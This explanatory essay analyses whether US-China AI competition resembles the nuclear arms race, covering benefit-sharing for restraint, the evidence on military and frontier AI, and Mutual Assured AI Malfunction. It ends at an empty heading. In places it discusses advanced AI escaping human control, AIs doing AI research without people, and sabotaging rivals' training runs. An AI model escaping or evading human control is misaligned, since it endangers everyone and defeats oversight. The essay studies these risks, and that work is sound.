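# AI as a strategic arms race: the nuclear comparison, benefit-sharing and restraint

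## What is being compared, and what is being proposed

Politicians, company heads and journalists often describe competition over artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race, usually with the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. The rivals today are the United States and China. Scholars also draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

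*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) takes an idea from the nuclear age, a pact between a *leader*, the state that is ahead in a technology race, and a *laggard*, the state that is behind. The laggard stays out of one line of research, and in return the leader shares some of what it has learned in other areas. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Before the treaty, from 1944 onwards, scientists and policymakers looked for a way to control atomic energy that would prevent an arms race and still let countries share the benefits, as *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts.

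### Terms from the nuclear age

In an *arms race*, rivals build up military power quickly, each in response to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with warheads, bombers and missiles. A *technology race* is a competition to reach a technical milestone first, whether or not the technology is a weapon. The nuclear example is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. Stafford and Trager point out that one more warhead added little once each superpower could largely destroy the other even after suffering an attack. In the race for the first bomb, by contrast, an almost finished weapon had almost no value, and nearly all the gain came from the last breakthrough. They think the pursuit of very advanced AI looks more like the race for the first bomb, except that half-finished AI is already useful for tasks ranging from defence to grading homework.

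Technology races can also push people into risks they would otherwise refuse. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The calculation was flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in 1945. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, attribute the American decision to go ahead with the bomb partly to fear of a German one. (Germany surrendered two months before the test, and the work went on.)

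A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. For example, a missile defence shield over American cities would harm nobody by itself, but Soviet planners had to consider that it could let the United States attack first and survive nuclear retaliation.

What the shield would threaten is *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter explained its importance in 1958, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, arguing against people who measured deterrence by matching the enemy's weapons. A single outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so the size of a force mattered less than how much of it would survive. Missile submarines, which are hard to find, became the usual answer.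 (Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, *counterforce*.)

*Strategic stability* means that no nuclear power would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, adds the condition that neither side has an incentive to expand its arsenal, and traces the idea's prominence to the US-Soviet arms talks of the later Cold War. Usage varies, and according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) study, people who want to redefine the term have never agreed on a definition. The standard example is the later Cold War, when each superpower could retaliate after a first strike. Even so, early-warning systems reported several attacks that weren't happening, and Stafford and colleagues count these false alarms among the times the world came close to nuclear war.

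The last term is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but it would keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and forgo its own bomb first, with little more than an American promise to disarm later. It refused, partly for this reason. Stafford and Trager see the same problem in paying a laggard to stay out of an AI race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

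### The argument as a chain of claims

The case for trading benefits for restraint rests on four claims:

1. States are racing for AI as they once raced for nuclear arms.
2. The race makes war or disaster more likely.
3. Sharing AI's benefits lowers what a state loses by not winning.
4. States will therefore accept *restraint*, meaning a commitment not to build, deploy or use a specified AI capability.

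The competition would be a nuclear-style arms race only if at least two governments were building up military power unusually fast in response to each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the defence analyst Paul Scharre's doubts about this. AI is a *general-purpose technology*, used across the whole economy like electricity, and nobody can count it the way inspectors count warheads. Military spending on it is also growing far more slowly than in real arms races. Scharre sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma. If he is right, the rest of the argument can still hold, since a bargain might ease a security dilemma too, but the nuclear record would be a weaker guide to how to do that.

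The claim about war and disaster needs a mechanism, because arms races do not reliably cause wars. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, the connection depends on the underlying rivalry, on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the two sides are really responding to each other or just modernising in parallel. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two routes to catastrophe, on top of the plain risk that the rival wins:

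- **War.** AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and makes the balance of power harder to read. Leaders only have to believe that their deterrent is in danger; they can be wrong about it and still fire first.
- **Loss of control.** Developers in a hurry skimp on safety and build systems that people cannot control. This requires a real trade-off between speed and safety, and rivals willing to make it.

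In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard with little chance of winning does not take risks with safety, but a capable and very hostile one will take them to get ahead. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a lopsided one.

*Benefit-sharing* could reduce what a state loses by not winning. It means deliberately giving other countries resources for AI, access to AI, or income from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state which can count on a share of the gains may do better by cutting its own investment than by entering a risky winner-takes-all contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. Two states each choose whether to race towards *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) or to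 pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. The loser gets nothing when W is 1 and 0.3 when W is 0.7. The lower W is, the less damage the states need to expect from an uncontrolled superintelligence for a pause to be stable.

That result supports the claim only if sharing can actually reduce W. The model takes W as given, and W combines the hostility between the states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed with which winning turns into military advantage. Sharing directly increases the benefits that spill over. That may be enough if governments are racing mainly for prosperity, but if they fear subordination, access to a rival's medical AI probably won't change their minds. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology can backfire, because it narrows the gap and may tempt a laggard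 into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

For states to accept restraint, each must prefer a mutual pause to racing alone and must trust the other to keep to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate the preference with a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) If neither state races, each gets 5 points; if one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither state therefore gains by breaking a mutual pause. This conclusion depends on the 5, which they raised from 3 because they expect deterrence and cooperation to reduce the dangers. At 3, a state would do just as well by racing alone.

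Trust is the harder part, since a state that pauses alone gets the payoff of 0. It would want *verification*, a way to check that the other side is keeping the agreement, and Roussel and colleagues accept that without it a moratorium could be unworkable even where self-interest favours one. It would also want some assurance that promises will be kept in the future. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government could use benefit-sharing in negotiations, describes a bleak version of this commitment problem, in which very advanced AI might let the leading state break almost any promise and suffer little for it, and other states, expecting this, might refuse deals they would otherwise want.

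### Three competitions under one word

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The declaration does not specify what there is to win, and people use "race" for at least three different competitions.

One competition is over military uses of AI, including drones, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, logistics and support for commanders. The arms-race label fits best here. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, but agree that this competition could include an arms race in military applications.

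Another competition is over building *frontier AI*, the most capable general systems at a given time. This is a technology race, if it is a race at all, and the main competitors are companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That compares AI to the wartime effort to build the first bomb, not to the decades of stockpiling that followed, though the two are often confused. The meaning of "superintelligence" is also often confused, because since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

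Economic adoption means getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. It has no finishing line, and one country's higher productivity need not make another poorer. The bargains under discussion would offer this kind of AI in return for restraint, rather than ration it.

The three affect one another because they use the same chips and often the same models, but an answer about one doesn't settle the others. For example, a ban on letting AI decide nuclear launches wouldn't slow frontier development, and a cap on frontier systems wouldn't stop armies from putting existing models into drones.

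### Sharing as fairness and sharing as payment

Most arguments for benefit-sharing are not about arms races. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives into economic growth and development, technological self-determination for low- and middle-income countries, and geopolitics, and they describe the first two as broadly altruistic. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) take the altruistic approach in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*. They worry that AI's current course will exclude billions of people from its benefits, especially outside rich countries. On that view, the countries with the least AI have the strongest claim to a share, whether or not they can offer anything in return.

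Sharing AI's benefits in exchange for restraint makes sense only with a state that has something to offer in return, such as an AI programme able to compete, control over chips, or the power to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The most valuable partner is therefore the main rival, which is also the recipient that Dennis and colleagues expect to raise the greatest political and security difficulties. A development programme could be completely fair and still have no effect on whether the United States and China hold back. Governments can also use sharing to compete, by winning markets from a rival or recruiting partners for export controls against it.

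*Sharing the AI Windfall* also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Money and monitored access to a model usually count as benefits, while a say in how the leader develops its most advanced systems is closer to power. The distinction is blurry, but it matters because a state asked to give up its own frontier programme may not accept benefits alone.

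### The main positions, and the order of the questions

In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely for a healthy lead, partly because it could then use some of that lead to work on safety. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz describes as an adaptation of nuclear deterrence. Each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and that threat would discourage either from seeking dominance. Others, including Stafford and Trager, look for a bargain. Some reject the description of an arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote, considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

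These camps overlap. Aschenbrenner expected the winner of the race to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation partly because they doubt that China is racing and think that talk of a race could start one.

Anyone designing or judging a bargain needs to take the disputes in order. The first is whether the competition is an arms race, because the answer affects which nuclear lessons carry over. The next is which uses of AI make war more likely, followed by what restraint would require, both in military systems and in the most capable general ones, including how anyone would check. The parties can work out what they would give up only once the restraint is specific, and they can then ask whether shared benefits could make up for it, what to share, and with whom. The record of nuclear technology sharing can then be used to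 test the plan. Getting governments to agree, including through the US-China talks of 2026, is a separate problem, and the strength of the whole case then depends on how well the four claims have held up.

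## Deciding whether AI competition is an arms race

The definition of an arms race gives four conditions to check:

1. At least two identifiable governments are competing.
2. What they are building has a military purpose.
3. They are building it fast.
4. Each would build less if the other did.

The fairest yardstick for "fast" is probably the growth of each country's overall defence budget. The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because two armies can buy the same weapon in response to the same war, and neither would stop if the other did.

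AI is too broad to judge as a whole, so the table assesses military AI, frontier development and economic adoption separately, as of December 2026.

| | Military AI | Frontier development | Economic adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival governments | Yes | Mostly companies, and mostly American ones | Yes, as trading rivals |
| Military purpose | Yes | In part | No, though armies buy from some of the same firms |
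| Fast build-up | Yes in American plans, unclear in China | Very fast in the US, slower in China | Yes |
| Mutual reaction | Some | Strong in US policy, weak in China's stated aims | Weak |
| Verdict | Probably an arms race at an early stage | A technology race | Economic competition |

The scholars cited in Hatz's review draw much the same line, accepting the label for military applications but not for AI as a whole. They object mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon system, and some of them write "technology race" instead. The review covers 43 works but cites only a handful on this point, and it dates from August 2025, before the largest American spending request. The general-purpose argument also has a limit, since steam power was a general-purpose technology too, and Britain and Germany still had an arms race in steam-driven battleships.

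### Military AI

The United States and China are the obvious rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the adversaries that the spending is meant to deter. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has bought AI systems to track US Navy ships and to wargame operations around Taiwan.

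Until recently, military spending on AI was modest. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The best-known estimate for China comes from 2021, when analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 18,300 public contracts and concluded that the PLA was probably spending over $1.6 billion a year on AI-enabled systems. The South China Morning Post's report on that study, *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, gives estimates for the Pentagon from the same period of $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. As far as outsiders could tell, the two militaries were spending similar amounts on AI itself,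 though secrecy on both sides makes the comparison rough.

The American plans for fiscal 2027 are much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics in contested areas, compared with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems a year earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. That looks like the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

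These figures overstate the build-up in AI. The $53.6 billion includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Without those, $25.7 billion remains, about double the previous year's $13.4 billion, not four times as much (the categories may not match exactly). Many of the drones will probably also contain little AI. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small ones for $1 billion, roughly $3,000 each.

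Congress may also never approve much of the money, because most of the autonomous warfare group's share depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority (Breaking Defense 2026). The bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides only $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the group. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion through reconciliation as a one-time investment. He expected one-way attack systems to number in the millions in the coming years.

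China's pace is harder to judge. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts China's official defence budget for 2026 at 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), a nominal rise of 7%. The rise is moderate, but the total doesn't show how much goes to AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that undeclared programmes have historically pushed real spending nearly a third above the reported figure. It also notes that the same budget document promises more state investment in AI. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) mentions that CSET has examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Such documents are much better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it spends.

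Evidence that each side is reacting to the other is mixed. In January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that, according to The Cipher Brief, is based on the view that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. That reasoning assumes a fast-moving rival. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the drone request to reporters, he pointed to the fighting in Ukraine. American planners would probably want large numbers of cheap drones even if China bought none.

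Military AI therefore clearly meets the first two conditions and partly meets the other two. Paul Scharre objects that military spending on AI is growing too slowly to count as an arms race. His objection would be much weaker if Congress funded the whole request, but he still has a good case if the Senate committee's figures stand.

### Frontier development

American leaders talk as if they were in a race to build the most capable AI systems. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Some policy has matched the talk. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because some officials believed that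 the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

The best evidence for a Chinese competitor is more recent. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, about $145 billion.

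The United States and China are also close enough in capability to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate from the same year that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a small lead in a supposedly winner-take-all contest. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, so the United States would keep a monopoly only if its advantage were immediately decisive.

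China is weaker in computing power. According to Transformer, Washington chose chips as the chokepoint for slowing Chinese progress, and Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals.

Most of the funding for frontier AI is private. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing combined, according to Transformer. The companies are mainly trying to beat each other, and they would have commercial reasons to do so even if China had no AI industry. Frontier development therefore fits the description of a technology race, which governments encourage, subsidise and sometimes obstruct.

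### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, goes further and calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance a fiction in significant respects. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes. He argues that China's government isn't trying to reach AGI first and use it to gain dominance, though he doesn't deny that China competes in AI.

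In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, that its leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

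Even the five-year plan's phrase is weaker than it looks in English. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Governments also don't normally announce crash programmes in terms as tentative as "explore development paths".

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view for different reasons. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to reach it.

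This evidence is good, but much of it comes from a small circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the essay with Loke, Transformer drew much of its article from a paper he co-authored, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, though Transformer also quotes China specialists at Carnegie, Brookings and Stanford who broadly agree with him. Nearly all of the evidence is also public, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a plan for industry. Reuters has reported at least one sign of tighter control, that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

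A bigger problem is that China's behaviour could come from a lack of interest or a lack of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China's restraint may last only as long as the shortage. The public evidence suggests that the Chinese state probably isn't racing towards superintelligence now, but it is a much weaker guide to what the state would do with ten times the computing power.

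Companies can also have commercial motives for describing AI competition as a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete with it. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the threat of China to oppose safety testing in California, ask for looser copyright rules and win defence contracts. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from people without a commercial interest.

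### Economic adoption

China's AI+ Initiative resembles the Internet+ programme of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with an ageing population. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Both governments want growth and customers, and would want them even if they had no rival.

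Armies draw on civilian industry, which complicates the question. The South China Morning Post reported that 60% of the 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA in CSET's data were private companies, most of them small and less than ten years old. But if supplying an army were enough to make an industry part of an arms race, almost all industrial growth would count. The RSIS commentary *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023) uses the phrase "commercial AI arms race" for rivalry between technology companies, but in that sense it means little more than fierce competition.

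### When the winner may be the AI

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, objects to the arms-race comparison for a different reason. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace's 2023 essay in Time, describes a classic arms race in which two countries keep spending money on weapons. Neither gains a relative advantage, but each would lose if it stopped alone. In theory, one of them could still get ahead and win. With AI, Grace argues, the winner may be the AI itself, if its goals conflict with those of people and nobody can control it. In that case, hurrying can be a losing move even for whoever gets there first.

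Grace compares AI competition to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint, and less carefully than he would. If the ice breaks, they all fall in.

Whether rushing is the losing move depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. Nobody knows any of these well. Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers suggests that the danger is not a fringe worry. Nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

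In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither race but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They accept the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If these assumptions are true, they argue, a race also makes great-power war and loss of control more likely, so a rational state would want to avoid it.

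Grace's argument is about whether states should race, but they may race even if they shouldn't. Leaders act on the dangers they believe in, and some may accept a substantial risk of losing control if they think the alternative is falling behind China. The people building the systems also have different incentives from everyone else. Most of the public has little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, as Grace points out, but Meta's investors and researchers have reason to. The argument also has little bearing on drones, where the ordinary logic of an arms race applies.

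### How the diagnosis goes wrong

If officials wrongly conclude that they are in a race, they can start one. They restrict the rival's access to technology, the rival concludes that it is under attack and builds its own technology, and each side treats the other's response as proof of a race. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, already sees American controls and Chinese responses reinforcing each other, and warns that a cornered China could look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

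Calling AI competition an arms race also weakens the people who might slow it down. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules inside China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies in the United States using the race to argue against regulation there. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

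The opposite mistake is to be so sure there is no race that one misses a real build-up. This mistake is easiest to make about military AI, where the figures for China are old and incomplete. Evidence about AGI is irrelevant there, because a government with no interest in superintelligence can still buy a million autonomous weapons. American commentators can also miss their own country's part if they treat the Pentagon's requests as routine modernisation but every Chinese purchase as a threat.

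Some signs would suggest that the label is false:

- The programme that the warnings describe doesn't appear. Altman's Chinese Manhattan Project is still missing nine years later.
- Warnings come mainly from people who would profit from the response, and independent China specialists don't share them.
- Chinese leaders keep putting money and political attention into adoption even when they can get more advanced chips.

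Others would suggest that denial has gone too far:

- PLA orders for AI and autonomous systems grow much faster than the 7% rise in the overall defence budget.
- The Chinese government gathers scarce chips into a few sites under central control.
- Chinese laboratories stop releasing their best models openly, or the state tightens its limits on researchers' travel and publications.
- Congress pays for most of the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons request, and Chinese planners cite it when they ask for more.

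A concentration of chips in China could mean that the sceptics had missed a programme or that American policy had provoked one. The dates would help distinguish the two. If planning began before the 2022 export controls, those controls could not have provoked it. If the programme started soon after a new American restriction, and Chinese officials gave that restriction as their reason, provocation would be the more likely explanation.

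## Deciding which nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Each nuclear policy depended on facts about nuclear weapons. For example, arms-control treaties could limit missiles because missiles are large enough for the other side to count. A policy carries over to AI only if the facts it depended on are also true of AI, so it makes sense to compare the two technologies one feature at a time.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Policy that depends on it | Does the policy transfer? |
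|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A weapon | A general-purpose technology | Banning or capping the technology itself | Fails for AI as a whole, may work for some military uses |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Treaties between governments | With changes |
| What outsiders can count | Warheads, missiles, bombers | Very little, since software is easy to copy and hide | Numerical ceilings | Fails for AI models |
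| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Controls on materials | With changes |
| Value of a bigger lead | Small once each side can destroy the other | Disputed, possibly rising | Settling for rough parity | Only if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI |
| Shared danger | Retaliation | Accidents and loss of control, as well as war | Deterrence by retaliation | Fails for accidents, though cooperation on safety may transfer |

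### What AI is for, and who builds it

Two governments can cap their warheads without affecting the rest of the economy, but a cap on AI would also affect hospitals, banks and schools. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two apart, and few governments would allow that.

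A general cap on AI, modelled on nuclear arms control, would therefore fail. Narrower limits might work if states first made their military systems easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a cartel of leading states and companies could require this, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They expect companies to join to win government business and keep access to lucrative markets. It's less clear why a government would join if it benefits from ambiguity about which systems are military.

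Governments develop, own and guard nuclear weapons, so a treaty between Washington and Moscow bound nearly everyone who mattered. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with AI, where the American military depends on private companies that the government controls much less. An AI treaty would need domestic law to bind those companies, and such law can be easily undone. McNamara's example of the government taking charge was President Biden's October 2023 order, which introduced the first binding American safety rules for AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments can still use treaties to restrain AI, but signing one would achieve less than it did in the Cold War.

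Networks of scientists, officials and industry experts helped to design nuclear arms control, and AI developers have issued public warnings much as nuclear scientists did. But McNamara notes that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than scientists on government nuclear programmes had. Governments can rely on experts for AI too, but they would need some whose income doesn't depend on the advice they give.

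### Counting and scarcity

Sarah Kreps notes that developers can copy code, conceal it or disclose it selectively. A cap on the number of AI models would mean little, since one company can run thousands of copies of the same model. Kreps also sees openness as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage.

Copying also makes theft more serious. Stealing a warhead gives a thief only one weapon, but a state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can run as many copies as its chips allow. In 2025 Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same collection, cited a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

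Controlling a scarce input is more likely to carry over to AI. Inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues, who want to adapt this approach to AI but warn of two limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a trained model, other people can use it with much less computing power than it took to train.

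Physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given AI capability needs, so regulators would have to keep revising any threshold based on chips. Controls on inputs therefore carry over to AI with changes. They would work better against a state that is trying to train a system than against one that already has a copy.

### How much a bigger lead is worth

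Rough parity was tolerable in the later Cold War because extra warheads gave either side little advantage. If a small lead in AI can grow into a decisive one, parity would be much harder to accept.

A Lowy Institute commentary describes a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The commentary concludes that both will race, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. This conclusion holds only if defeat looks nearly as bad as catastrophe to each government. A leader who expected to survive defeat with the country intact would have much less reason to take the risk.

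The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection, thinks that a nuclear-armed state would survive. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7% of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. The United States has far more warheads, soldiers and money, but it hasn't forced North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI would change this only if it allowed a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely, partly because nobody could test either before relying on it.

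His case is strongest on invasion and regime survival. He accepts that AI could give a state an edge over countries without nuclear weapons or in fights over marginal territory, and that a modest improvement in the ability to attack nuclear forces could set off another arms buildup. He takes no position on whether AI might escape control. Karl Mueller, another contributor, shares Rendall and colleagues' worry that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs about their deterrent.

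The disagreement matters for any bargain because, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage, W, is small. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser keeps its territory and government, so W is already well below 1 for the United States, China and Russia, even without benefit-sharing. States without nuclear weapons wouldn't have that protection.

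### The shared danger

A threat of retaliation can deter only harm that somebody chooses to do. Nuclear weapons are inert and very hard to launch by accident, as Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, whereas an advanced AI system might escape human control on its own. Threatening a government might discourage it from building such a system, but would not stop the system once it had escaped.

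Cooperation on safety is a more promising precedent. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing information could be enough for simpler technologies, but more complex ones required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Sharing AI safety methods that reveal how a frontier system works would probably be difficult for the same reason.

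The superpowers also found they had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from other states. Fearon thinks the United States and China may find a similar interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists and other small groups, a danger he considers more likely than AI-enabled conquest. But controls would be harder to design than they were for nuclear weapons, because wide access to the same biology probably has enormous benefits.

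It would also be harder to start. After Hiroshima, nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but governments have no comparable shared view of what AI might do.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

The best-known attempt to adapt a nuclear strategy to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the stand-off that second-strike capability produced in the Cold War.

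If an American project came close to superintelligence, China would have a reason to sabotage it. The United States might be able to use the system to dominate China, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, and China couldn't rely on American promises in either case. China might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, bombing data centres and finally attacking targets unrelated to AI. Because the United States would expect this, it wouldn't try to get far ahead alone. China would hold back too, because the United States could do the same to Chinese projects.

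The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research without people and build the next generation of AI. This could turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in capability.

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and partly advice on how to make such threats less dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) advises governments to discuss what they would find intolerable, agree on the steps of escalation and develop ways to inspect each other's projects. It also advises them not to protect AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

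MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, but a state carrying out a MAIM threat attacks first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers MAIM an inversion of MAD because the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is pre-emption. They say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. The Iranian case is closer, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China both have them.

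### Whether the threat would deter

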